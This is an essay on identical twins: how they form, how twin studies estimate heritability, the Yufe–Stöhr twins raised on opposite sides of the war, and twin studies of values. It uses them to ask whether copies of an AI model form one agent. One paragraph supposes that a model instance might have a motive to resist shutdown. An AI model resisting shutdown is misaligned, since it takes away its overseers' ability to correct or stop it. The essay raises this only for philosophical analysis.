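# Identical twins and whether a shared origin makes a single agent

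## What identical twins share, and what would make them one agent

Identical, or monozygotic, twins are two people who developed from a single fertilised egg. They arise in about four pregnancies in a thousand, start life with the same genome, and usually share a womb, a home and an age. Fraternal, or dizygotic, twins come from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Since the nineteenth century scientists have compared the two kinds of twins to find out how strongly differences between people are associated with differences in their genes. Identical twins also bear on the philosophical question of whether beings with a common origin and similar characters are, for that reason alone, one agent acting through several bodies. That question has become practical now that developers run many copies of one AI model at once.

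### From one egg to two people

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly, and within days the cells form a hollow ball, the blastocyst. Its outer layer develops mainly into the chorion, the outer membrane around the fetus, which helps to form the placenta. A clump of cells inside the ball, the inner cell mass, develops into the fetus. Identical twins result when an embryo separates into two groups of cells and each group develops into a whole body. *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning* (Jin, Han and Zenker, 2024) reviews evidence from fertility clinics and from mice that a loosely packed inner cell mass splits more easily, either as fluid fills the ball or as the embryo squeezes out of its shell through a narrow hole. Why embryos split in natural pregnancies is still not fully understood.

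The embryologist George Corner proposed in 1955 that the day of the split determines what twins share in the womb. In the textbook version, a split in the first three days gives each twin its own chorion and amnion, the inner sac of fluid. A split between days 4 and 8 leaves them with one chorion and two amnions, one between days 8 and 13 leaves them sharing both, and a later one can produce conjoined twins. *New insights into the (epi)genetics of twinning* reports that about a third of identical pairs have separate chorions, nearly two thirds share only a chorion, and fewer than one in a hundred also share an amnion. The timetable is less certain than these figures. Clinics have transferred a single blastocyst and seen twins with separate chorions, which should be impossible if separate chorions require a split before the blastocyst forms.

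Genome sequencing has begun to provide more direct evidence of how identical twins form. Cells gain roughly one new mutation at each early division, so researchers can use the mutations to reconstruct a family tree of cells. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis*, traced that tree in 22 identical pairs. In three pairs, the twins descended from two separate early lineages. In ten, one twin's body came entirely from one of the two lineages that made up the other's, and its founding cell appeared about five divisions later. In the remaining nine, both twins came from much the same mixture of lineages. The pattern tracked whether the twins shared an amnion, not whether they shared a chorion, so Corner's scheme looks half right at best.

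The same mutations make "identical" twins slightly different genetically. Yoon and colleagues put the average genetic distance at about 3 mutations for twins who had shared an amnion and about 10 or 11 for the others. An earlier study of 381 pairs, cited in *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome*, found about 5 on average, with none in some pairs and more than a hundred in others. These differences are tiny in a genome of some three billion letters. Twins who had shared a chorion had also exchanged blood, and their cord blood contained a mixture of cells from both.

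None of this makes them one organism. Ethicists disagree about whether an embryo that might still split is already an individual. O’Keeffe and Mendz (2025) suggest in *Twinning and Individuation* that individuality may be settled very early, while others place it around day 14. Both sides agree that there are two individuals once the embryo has split.

From then on each twin has her own body, and so her own brain, senses and memories. If one overhears a secret, the other doesn't know it until somebody tells her. Differences begin before birth. In *The Importance of Twin Studies for Individual Differences Research*, the psychologist Nancy Segal lists several causes of differences between twins, including unequal exchange of blood in the womb, the order of delivery, and later injury to one twin. In about a quarter of pairs, one twin is left-handed and the other right-handed.

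### How researchers measure the likeness

Francis Galton described the basic comparison in 1875. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs and compute the twin correlation, which is usually between 0 and 1 and measures how closely co-twins match relative to the differences in the population. A correlation of 0.50 means, roughly, that half of the variation in the population lies between pairs and half within them, not that twins agree half the time.

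The next step divides those differences among three sources. Heritability, written h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², covers influences that make people from one family more alike. Everything else, e², is the non-shared environment: separate experiences, chance in development, errors of measurement. Identical twins have all their genes in common and fraternal twins half of those that vary, while both kinds of pair have a common upbringing. If genetic effects simply add up, the two correlations should therefore be

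rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

where MZ stands for identical and DZ for fraternal pairs. Subtracting the lower line from the upper leaves half the heritability, and the rest follows:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Geneticists call this Falconer's formula. Suppose a questionnaire on appetite for risk gave a correlation of 0.50 for identical pairs and 0.30 for fraternal ones (the figures are invented). Heritability would be 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, the shared environment 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and the non-shared environment 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Half of the variation would then come from whatever makes two people with the same genes and parents differ.

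Some of that half may be measurement error. A person who takes the same test twice seldom gets the same score, and the formula counts this variation as non-shared environment. Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, argue that researchers should model such error separately, since otherwise they may underestimate heritability. So twins may be more alike than a modest correlation between their scores suggests.

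If the method's main assumption fails, the estimate can be biased the other way, upward. The method assumes that identical and fraternal pairs have equally similar surroundings, at least in the respects that affect the trait. But parents may dress identical twins alike, and teachers may confuse them. If such treatment by itself raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.45 to 0.50 in the example, the true heritability would be 0.30, but the formula would still give 0.40. Segal answered in 1990 that critics must show both that the treatment differs and that the difference affects the trait, and she cited several studies that had found little effect on ability, personality or interests. Critics have since challenged the assumption for particular traits. Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, argue that for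 schizophrenia the treatment that matters is bullying, abuse and neglect in childhood, and that the assumption is unlikely to hold if identical twins match more closely in those. However, *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* explains that the assumption still holds when identical twins have more similar experiences because their genes lead them to seek or provoke the same things.

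The dispute matters less to the question of agency than one might expect, because it concerns why twins are alike, and the correlation between them is the same whichever side is right. Heritability describes a population, not a particular pair of twins or how they make decisions. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) stress in *How to estimate heritability* that an estimate belongs to the population it came from and may not apply in another place or time. Even a correlation of 1 would show only that two people scored the same, and two sisters with equally high scores for competitiveness might be fierce rivals.

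### Three marks of a single agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act. It is more useful here to add that an agent has goals and a view of its situation, and chooses its actions based on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out three conditions given by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process the two and act on the result.

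Having a body is not on that list, and List and Pettit argue that companies, governments and universities can meet the conditions as wholes, so many human bodies may make up one further agent. Carol Rovane (2014) goes further. She holds that an agent's rational unity is always a product of effort and will, even within one human being, and that it can arise in a group, in a whole human life or in part of one. If she is right, a shared origin could not make two beings one agent, because they would have to achieve that unity. One can reject so strong a view and still accept that counting agents means looking at how choices come about.

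The three conditions give three marks of a single agent when applied to several bodies. Common information means that each body can use what the others learn when it chooses. One set of goals means that the bodies rank outcomes the same way, so none gains by another's loss. One decision process means that a single weighing of reasons settles what every body does, as one person's deliberation settles what both her hands do.

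Each mark can occur without the others. Chess players both see the whole board but want opposite results. Two rescuers who have lost radio contact want to find the same child, but neither knows which valley the other has searched. Two polite strangers who meet in a corridor have the same information and both want to let each other past, but they still step to the same side and block each other because each decides alone. A common decision process is the strongest evidence of a single agent. Common information is the weakest, since enemies can have it and the departments of a well-run firm often lack it.

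By these criteria, ordinary identical twins are two agents, however alike they are. Victor and Vincent McKusick were born on a farm in Maine in 1921, and *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) includes photographs in which they are hard to tell apart at both 8 and 80. Victor became a founder of medical genetics, and Vincent became chief justice of Maine's supreme court. Their talent and drive may well have had a common source, but Victor did not deliberate on the court's judgments and would have had to read them to know what they were.

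### Goals that mention their holder

People most easily misjudge the mark about goals, because two people can want "the same thing" in two senses. Philosophers distinguish these senses with terms that Derek Parfit introduced and Thomas Nagel adopted. An agent-relative goal refers to its holder ("that I get the prize"), while an agent-neutral goal does not ("that the forest survives"). The distinction originally applied to reasons and moral theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with two such theories. Egoism is agent-relative because it directs each person to pursue her own welfare. Utilitarianism, at least in one standard form, is agent-neutral because it directs everyone to promote welfare, no matter whose. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives all agents common aims, and an agent-relative one gives different agents different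 aims.

Suppose twins have exactly the same disposition to want the prize. They would state their goals in identical words, but "I" refers to a different person when each twin says it, so the outcomes they want exclude each other. Their perfect likeness produces this conflict, and making them more alike in ambition would intensify it. Agent-relative goals don't always conflict (both sisters can get their own breakfast), but likeness does nothing to prevent conflict. Likeness does help when the goal is agent-neutral. If both want the forest to survive, each is content for the other to save it. They then have one of the three marks, though they may still disagree about how to save the forest.

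### The inference that twins put to the test

Hardly anyone would argue that identical twins have one will because they share an origin and have similar dispositions, but the same argument sounds much more plausible when applied to software. A language model consists of weights, which are numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to its input. An operator can run thousands of copies of the same weights, each with its own input. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, after which somebody's network turns out to have been misused. They ask whether the original and its copies are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, each with its own task and memory.

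Liability depends on whether a shared origin makes a single agent, Arbel and colleagues argue, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that made the choice. In a Brazilian paternity case, one of two identical twins had fathered a child, but a DNA test could not show which because they shared a genome. Neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay.

Whether copies of a model are one agent also matters for shutdown. If all the copies pursue unified goals, ending one conversation does little to hinder them, since the others carry on. But if each conversation is an agent with its own goal, ending it ends that agent, which may have a motive to resist. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests how a model views its copies by telling it that an exact duplicate is running elsewhere and asking whether the duplicate is itself. Philosophers have not settled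 what to count as the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates, including the model, the running instance and the thread of a conversation.

The inference is that a common origin plus likeness of at least some degree d is enough to make one agent. Suppose twins reach degree t. Since they are two agents, the inference fails if d is t or lower. If d is higher than t, twins don't meet the condition, so they can't be counterexamples.

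In the studies that Segal (2017) reports, the typical correlation between identical twins' personalities was about 0.5, whereas two copies of a model have exactly the same weights. A defender of the inference can therefore grant everything about twins and say that copies are alike enough to be one agent even if twins are not. But this defence needs an account of how greater likeness would produce common information, common goals or a common decision, and that account can't be taken for granted. Suppose that two perfect duplicates, with the same habits and reaction times, reach a gap in a wall from opposite sides at the same moment. The gap is wide enough for only one person, and each duplicate sees exactly the same scene. Either both will step forward or both will hold back, and nothing in their likeness can settle which of them goes first.

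## Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr, raised in opposed countries

Real twins never match as exactly as those two duplicates and never face exactly the same scene. Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr seemed to have much the same temperament, but they grew up in very different surroundings. They were born in Port of Spain, Trinidad, on 16 January 1933, to a Romanian Jewish father and a German Catholic mother, who separated about six months later. Jack stayed with his father in Trinidad, then a British colony. Oskar's mother took him to Germany, where his grandmother brought him up while his mother worked in Italy as a nursemaid.

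### Two boyhoods and a cold reunion

Oskar's grandmother warned him never to reveal that his father was Jewish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jack Yufe dies at 82* (2015). At school he greeted the principal with "Heil Hitler", like the other pupils, and he joined the Hitler Youth. Segal, who later studied the brothers, describes him as very pro-German but not a Nazi, and points out that he was only 12 when the war ended.

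Jack saw the war mainly in newsreels, but other children often beat him up because he was a white, red-haired boy in a mostly Black and Indian society. At 15 he went to live in Venezuela with an aunt who had been in Dachau. She was the only one of his father's relatives in Europe to survive the Holocaust, and she urged him to move to Israel. He went reluctantly at 16 and served in the navy there.

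Each brother had dreamed of killing the other. Oskar confessed years later that he had dreamed of shooting Jack down in a dogfight, and Jack had a nightmare in which he killed Oskar with a bayonet.

They met again in 1954, when Jack stopped in Germany on his way to the United States. They had almost no language in common. Oskar worried about antisemites in the family, so he told Jack not to mention being Jewish and hid the luggage tags that showed he had come from Israel. Their likeness bothered them too. Both had arrived at the station with a neat moustache, wire-rimmed glasses and a light sports jacket, and each asked the other why he was wearing the same things. They disagreed about politics and history and parted with no intention of meeting again.

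Twenty-five years later Jack's wife showed him a magazine article about another pair of separated twins, whom psychologists at the University of Minnesota were studying. Jack thought the university might be neutral ground for talking things over, and in 1979 he and Oskar became the seventh pair in the study. Thomas Bouchard, the psychologist who led it, said he had never seen identical twins with such different backgrounds, yet he found the two strikingly similar in temperament and even in how fast they talked. Jack had always assumed he picked up his habit of fidgeting with rubber bands and paper clips from his father, but then he saw Oskar doing it too.

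The brothers visited each other afterwards, though Jack estimated that they spent no more than a month together as adults. Both were hot-tempered and competitive, and they once competed over who had the better technique for cleaning a car window. Jack's son told the Press Herald that they learned never to discuss politics or religion. Segal thought that they came to care deeply for each other, but when she asked Jack whether he loved his brother, he answered that they didn't even know if they liked each other. He stayed away from Oskar's funeral in 1997, partly because he feared that seeing his face would upset the family.

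Segal reports that in one conversation about their childhoods, each twin realised he would have grown up with the views he now loathed if they had changed places. Jack told her, "If we had been switched, I would have taken Oskar's place for sure."

### One disposition, two loyalties

Segal thinks that the twins handled their fears in the same way and that only the content differed. Oskar feared people would find out about his Jewish father, so he became very pro-German. Jack, who lived under British rule, feared people would find out about his German mother, so he became very pro-British.

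On this reading, the brothers had the same disposition to side with the people around them when their origins put them at risk. A boy with that disposition would support Germany if he grew up in wartime Germany and Britain if he grew up in Trinidad, much as copies of one language model can act differently when given different instructions. This also explains why the twins agreed late in life that they would have swapped loyalties if they had swapped surroundings.

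People with the same disposition can therefore have opposite goals, and the brothers might have served in opposing armies had they been ten years older. Both boys could have said "I want my country to win", an agent-relative goal, and meant different countries. The goals become agent-neutral if they are restated as "that Germany wins" and "that Britain wins", but each boy held only one of them, and they still can't both be achieved. The brothers also lacked the other two marks of a single agent, common information and a common decision process.

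Some dispositions have a fixed object. Both brothers loved butter and spicy food, and someone who loves butter loves the same thing in Germany as in Trinidad. Loyalty, faith and obedience are different, because a person can be loyal, devout or obedient by temperament and still need to learn from others whom to serve. Two people with the same capacity for loyalty may become comrades or enemies, depending on who taught them.

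Segal's reading is open to doubt. It rests on what two middle-aged men remembered about their childhood fears, and no one can test it by swapping the boys. The rule also fits many other people. Most children side with the country they grow up in, whether or not they have anything to hide, so the twins' genes may have had little to do with it. But that would hardly support the view that similar dispositions make one agent, since millions of boys on both sides of the war would then have shared the tendency to side with those around them without being one agent.

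### What the Minnesota study measured

The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart ran from 1979 to 1999 and included 137 separated pairs, 81 identical and 56 fraternal. Each pair spent a week taking psychological and medical tests. The design addresses a weakness of ordinary twin studies, in which each pair shares a home as well as genes. Segal explains that if identical twins are separated in early infancy and grow up in surroundings that are unrelated in the respects that matter, their similarity directly estimates the genetic influence. In Falconer's formula, their correlation equals h² (heritability), and subtracting it from the correlation for identical twins raised together gives c² (the effect of shared environment).

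Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988), in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, gave a personality questionnaire to all four kinds of pair. It has 11 basic scales, for traits such as aggression, achievement and avoidance of harm. The median correlations across those scales, with the number of pairs in brackets, were:

| | Raised apart | Raised together |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.49 (44) | 0.51 (217) |
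| Fraternal twins | 0.21 (27) | 0.23 (114) |

For identical twins, c² is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and it is the same for fraternal pairs, so growing up together added almost nothing to the twins' similarity. Using a fuller model, Tellegen and colleagues estimated heritabilities between 0.39 and 0.58 and found that a shared home made more than a negligible difference on only 2 of 14 measures. Two years later, Bouchard and his colleagues reported in *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) that identical twins raised apart were about as similar as those raised together in interests and social attitudes as well as personality.

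Segal links about half of the variation to the non-shared environment, in reply to readers who took the 1988 result to mean that upbringing doesn't matter. Parents may well affect each child differently.

The correlations are also not evidence that identical twins are nearly one person. When people retook the same questionnaire after 30 days, their two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.89, so measurement error can explain only a small part of the gap between the twins' correlation of 0.49 and a perfect 1. A typical twin's personality was much less like her sister's than like her own a month earlier.

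The scales also measure how people tend to react, but mostly not what they react to. One of them, traditionalism, contributes to a broader score on which high scorers describe themselves as restrained, deferential and conventional. A conventional German Catholic and a conventional Israeli Jew could both score high while keeping different traditions. So we can't infer from the correlations whether two twins would take the same side in a war, though surveys of what twins value come closer to measuring this.

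Jack and Oskar were unusually cool towards each other for separated twins. When Segal asked the separated twins about their relationship, around 80 per cent of the identical twins and about 60 per cent of the fraternal twins felt closer to their twin than to a best friend, or found the twin more familiar.

### Chosen stories and incomplete separation

The psychologist Jay Joseph, the study's most persistent critic, attacks stories like this one in Mad in America's *“Bewitching Science” Revisited*. He argues that until the first major results came out between 1988 and 1990, the public knew the study mainly through a few remarkable pairs whom the researchers had introduced to journalists. Dan Sivolella and Michael Meredith, separated twins from Indiana, thought they were no more alike than two people picked at random, and hardly anybody wrote about them after one early book. Likeness can also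 affect which twins are found. Two firemen from New Jersey, for example, found each other because a colleague saw one of them at a convention and mistook him for the other.

Joseph adds that two men of the same age often have the same glasses and moustache because of when they were born. Bouchard conceded that some of the similarities were surely coincidences, since strangers at parties also find astonishing similarities and his twins had spent fifty hours filling in questionnaires.

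Twins may also embellish. Two women in the study told Bouchard that they had both wanted to be opera singers, then later admitted, laughing, that neither could sing a note. Joseph writes that Jack and Oskar exchanged letters before they met in 1954 and kept writing for the next 25 years. They later sold their life stories to a Hollywood producer, so they had a financial motive to seem as alike, and as separate, as possible. Joseph has no proof that they invented anything, but his objections are good reasons to put little weight on the jackets and the rubber bands.

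The statistics are harder to dismiss, because they cover unremarkable pairs as well as striking ones. Critics mainly object that many "separated" twins were not very separate, and the mathematician David Bessis made the same objection in the title of his essay, *Twins reared apart do not exist*. In *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure*, Joseph reviewed the case histories of 75 pairs from older studies. In 56 of them the twins had been in contact while growing up, and in 25 they had parted at 12 months or later. Joseph also noted in Mad in America (2020) that a Swedish team counted twins as reared apart if they had separated by the age of 11.

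The Minnesota pairs look better in this respect, though not perfect. In the 1988 sample, half the pairs had been separated by about ten weeks of age, and the latest separation was at four and a half years. The median time from separation to first contact was nearly 34 years, but some pairs had met occasionally throughout childhood.

Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, answers that his team studied twins reared apart, not twins who had never met, and that the variation in contact lets researchers test whether contact makes twins alike. If it did, pairs with more contact should match more closely. Most of this argument has been about IQ. Susan Farber, an earlier critic, had sorted 82 pairs from the literature by how separate they were. Bouchard found an IQ correlation of 0.76 for the 39 most separate pairs, against 0.75 for all 82. Howard Taylor, another critic, had found a higher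 correlation for twins raised by relatives (0.75) than for those raised by unrelated families (0.56). When Bouchard repeated the comparison with a second IQ test from the same studies, the correlation was lower for twins raised by relatives (0.66) than for those raised by unrelated families (0.77).

These replies show that the critics' patterns were fragile, but a few dozen pairs is too small a sample to rule out a moderate effect of contact.

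Joseph (2022) also objected in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ Study* that the 1990 paper left out the fraternal twins' IQ results and that outsiders could not see the raw data. Bouchard replied that there were too few fraternal pairs at the time, and that the university's ethics board required him to keep the twins' data confidential. One pair in a 1937 study had sued the researchers for publishing their IQ scores.

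The personality figures for fraternal twins were published, and they count against growing up in the same era as the explanation for the likeness. Separated fraternal twins are also the same age, and all but 4 of the 27 pairs were of the same sex, yet their median correlation was less than half that of the identical twins. With so few pairs, though, the correlation on any one scale could easily be off by 0.2. A critic can add that people may treat identical twins alike because they look alike. Bouchard cites a study of unrelated look-alikes, whose personalities did not match.

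A newer analysis, Horvath and Fabricant's *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (2025), gives upbringing a larger role. It grouped separated pairs by how much their schooling had differed. As schooling diverged, the average gap in IQ rose from 5.8 points to 12.1 and then 15.1, and the correlation between twins' IQs fell from 0.87 to 0.56. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group with the most different schooling had only 10 of the 87 pairs, according to ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*. If the effect is real, the close match in IQ that earlier teams reported depended partly on twins having had similar schools.

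The timing of Jack and Oskar's contact matters more than the amount. They began writing to each other in the early 1950s, after Oskar had been through the Hitler Youth and Jack had moved to Israel. The letters might explain some matching habits, but they began too late to explain how the boys came to take opposite sides.

The objection that journalists choose striking pairs is also weaker here than it would be against an estimate of heritability. Anyone who holds that a common origin and similar dispositions are always enough to make one agent has to explain this pair, even though one pair cannot show how often separated twins end up with opposed loyalties.

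Joseph's doubts weaken the case at one point. If the brothers exaggerated their likeness, they may never have had the same disposition, and a defender can say that they were not alike enough. Outsiders cannot check this, because the brothers' test scores remain confidential.

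## Surveys of what twins value

Jack and Oskar's test scores are confidential, but psychologists have surveyed thousands of other twins about what they want from life. One of the three marks of a single agent is a common set of goals, and the twins' answers bear on this more directly than personality scores do.

### How psychologists measure values

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. Most researchers work with ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished by the goal behind each. Nine of them fall into four groups:

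| Group | Values | What a high scorer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | status and control over others; success by society's standards |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | the welfare of people close to her; the welfare of everyone |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | to choose for herself; novelty and excitement |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | safety and order; to meet expectations; to keep up customs |

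The tenth value, hedonism, or the pursuit of pleasure, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranged all ten in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together next to each other. Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, and openness is opposite conservation.

Values are closer to goals than personality traits are. A trait is a way of behaving, whereas a value is something a person thinks worth having, and a person's values don't always match their traits. A shy woman may badly want power, and an impulsive one may value self-restraint because she has so little of it. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* therefore places values in a second layer of personality, which psychologists call characteristic adaptations.

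In the most common questionnaire, people read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each one is like them. One description, used to measure how much people value power, is of someone who finds it important to be in charge and tell others what to do. Since nearly everyone approves of most values to some degree, researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings to show how important each value is to them relative to the others.

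Some values are hard to distinguish from personality traits. A portrait for stimulation, for example, describes somebody who likes risks and looks for adventures, a description that could also appear in a personality test. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011), in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, found a correlation of 0.46 between valuing self-direction and the trait of autonomy. The overlap is real, but the squared correlation is 0.21, so about four fifths of the variation in either measure is unrelated to the other.

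### How closely twins match

Children can answer such questions by the age of seven. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, including 62 identical pairs. An experimenter showed each child twenty cartoon stickers, two for each value, with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful". The child sorted them into five levels of importance, placing only two stickers at the top and two at the bottom. The twins in each pair did this separately, with different experimenters.

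The identical twins' correlations were 0.45 for self-enhancement, 0.37 for conservation, 0.31 for self-transcendence and 0.19 for openness to change. For the first three, Uzefovsky and colleagues estimated heritabilities of 47, 31 and 29 per cent and attributed the rest of the variation to the non-shared environment. For openness to change, fraternal twins correlated about as closely as identical twins (0.20 against 0.19), so Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 2 × (0.19 − 0.20) = −0.02, effectively zero. In the fitted model, the shared environment accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in openness and the non-shared environment for 81 per cent.

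With so few pairs, these estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the genetic share of openness ran from 0 to 40 per cent, so the study did not rule out a genetic effect. A shared home may also matter more for conservation than the estimate of zero suggests. Children from religious families valued conservation more than other children did, and Uzefovsky and colleagues took this as a sign that religion promotes such values, since seven-year-olds don't choose their family's religion. If they are right, the shared environment must have some effect, and the confidence interval allows for one of up to 32 per cent. But religious parents may also pass on genes that make conservation attractive.

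Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave a shortened version of the portrait questionnaire to German twins aged 7 to 11 and to their parents. Schermer had earlier given the full version to Australian twins aged 18 to 33. The identical twins' correlations, after adjustment for age and sex, were:

| Value | German children (138 pairs) | Australian adults (133 pairs) |
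|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Universalism | not measured | 0.35 |
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Tradition | not measured | 0.52 |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The averages are 0.35 for the children and 0.30 for the adults, well below the 0.5 that is typical of personality. On this evidence, identical twins are less alike in their values than in their personalities, though measurement error from the short value scales accounts for some of the gap. The two samples also differ on achievement by more than chance would easily explain, which may be due to age or country.

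According to Schermer and colleagues, nine of the ten values in the Australian survey, all except achievement, showed a genetic effect, with heritabilities from 10.8 to 38 per cent. But the confidence interval excluded zero only for benevolence, tradition and conformity, so the evidence for the other six is weaker.

In the 2011 study, Schermer and colleagues used an older method, in which people rank two lists of 18 values each, and computed seven scores from the rankings. Correlations for the 93 identical pairs were higher in this study, ranging from 0.37 for enjoyment to 0.68 for prosocial values, and heritabilities ranged from 36 to 63 per cent.

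*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the twin studies of values published up to then. Identical twins matched more closely than fraternal twins on most values in most studies, and statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. This range makes values look more heritable than the full set of results does, because it leaves out estimates too weak to reach significance, such as the Australian estimate of 10.8 per cent for power. Growing up in the same family generally had a weaker effect than genes. The non-shared environment, which includes separate experiences and chance in development, contributed to every value.

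The German data included 388 mothers and 249 fathers, so Kandler and colleagues could also study how parents pass on their values. Children resembled their parents only slightly, with most correlations between 0.05 and 0.20, and shared genes explained most of that resemblance. Parents may still teach values in a way that these correlations don't measure. If nearly all parents teach that kindness matters more than power, nearly all children will rank kindness higher, and a correlation measures only the remaining differences.

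### The chance of landing on the same side

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to picture. It may help to ask how often two twins fall on the same side of the population's median, so that both care about a value more than most people do, or both care less. If scores follow a normal distribution and the twins' correlation is r, the probability is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula follows from a drawing. Put both twins' scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write the second twin's score as

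y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z

where x is the first twin's score and z is an independent normal quantity on the same scale. Plot x and z as a point on a plane. Because they are independent and equally spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first twin is above the median in one half of the plane. The second is above it in another half, turned from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The twins disagree only in the two wedges between the boundaries, which take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. What remains is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is the same as the formula above.

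For r = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, so P = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. To get the chance of agreement on ten independent values, raise P to the tenth power:

| Correlation | Same side on one value | Same side on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 21% |
| 0.98 | 94% | 52% |

Twins whose scores correlate at 0.5 would fall on the same side of the median for between six and seven of the ten values on average, compared with five for strangers. At a correlation of 0.9, about four pairs in five would still fall on opposite sides for at least one value. The correlation would have to reach about 0.98 before half of all pairs fell on the same side for all ten.

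Complete agreement must be more common than the last column suggests, because Schwartz's ten values are not independent, and scores on neighbouring values in the circle tend to rise and fall together. If the circle's two axes captured all the differences in people's values, twins would agree on both axes 44 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 73 per cent of the time at 0.9. The median is also a crude dividing line. Two sisters just above and just below it count as disagreeing, though they may want almost the same thing. Two who are both above it count as agreeing even if they are far apart.

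### Correcting for measurement error

As with personality, measurement error makes twins' values look less alike than they are. The standard correction uses the reliability of the scale, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If both twins take the same test, then

corrected correlation = observed correlation / reliability

If a scale has a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The chance that the twins fall on the same side of the median then rises from 67 to 71 per cent, and the chance that they do so on all ten of ten independent values rises from 1.7 to 3.5 per cent.

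The correction matters more for values than for personality because the values scales are shorter. Reliability averaged about 0.71 for the German children. When Kandler and colleagues allowed for it, the average share of the non-shared environment fell from 65 to 50 per cent, which means the identical twins' average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.50 by the formula e² = 1 − rMZ. The Minnesota study's personality questionnaire is more reliable, with a retest correlation of 0.89, so correction raises its median for separated identical twins only from 0.49 to 0.55. After correction, most of the gap between values and personality disappears.

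The correction can give impossible values when reliability is poorly estimated. In the ranking study, Schermer and colleagues reported reliabilities between 0.17, for a two-item security scale, and 0.52, for the prosocial scale. Dividing the twins' correlations by these gives 0.47/0.17 = 2.8 for security and 0.68/0.52 = 1.3 for prosocial values, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. These reliabilities are poor estimates here because they measure how well the items on a scale agree with one another. In a ranking, moving one item up pushes others down, so items that belong together can look unrelated even if people would give the same ranking again a week later.

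A defender of the inference from likeness to a single agent cannot count on better tests to eliminate all the differences between identical twins. In *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues followed Danish and American twins for three to four years to find out what kept their political views stable. Individual life experience helped keep views on social questions stable in both countries. Random errors on one questionnaire would not reappear years later, so at least some of the differences between co-twins must be real and lasting.

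### Politics, religion and morality

The closest matches come from political and religious attitudes. Psychologists often measure two political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and established conventions. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups, especially one's own, rank above others.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite an earlier German study that combined people's own answers with ratings by others who knew them. After correction for error, the correlation between identical twins was 0.88 for authoritarianism and 0.66 for social dominance orientation, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for fraternal twins.

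The 2025 study covered 1,440 twin families. Its scales had only four items each and low reliability, so the correction made a large difference. After Kandler and colleagues applied it, individual experience accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 per cent in dominance, which implies identical-twin correlations of about 0.86 and 0.63. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* gives uncorrected estimates for another sample, which imply correlations of about 0.63 for authoritarianism but only 0.32 for dominance, 0.32 for trust in other people and 0.40 for altruism.

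Authoritarianism therefore seems to run unusually strongly in families. Kandler and colleagues suggest this is because authoritarianism concerns cohesion within a group. Disagreements about obedience and discipline cause quarrels at home, whereas views about which groups should dominate mostly matter outside the home.

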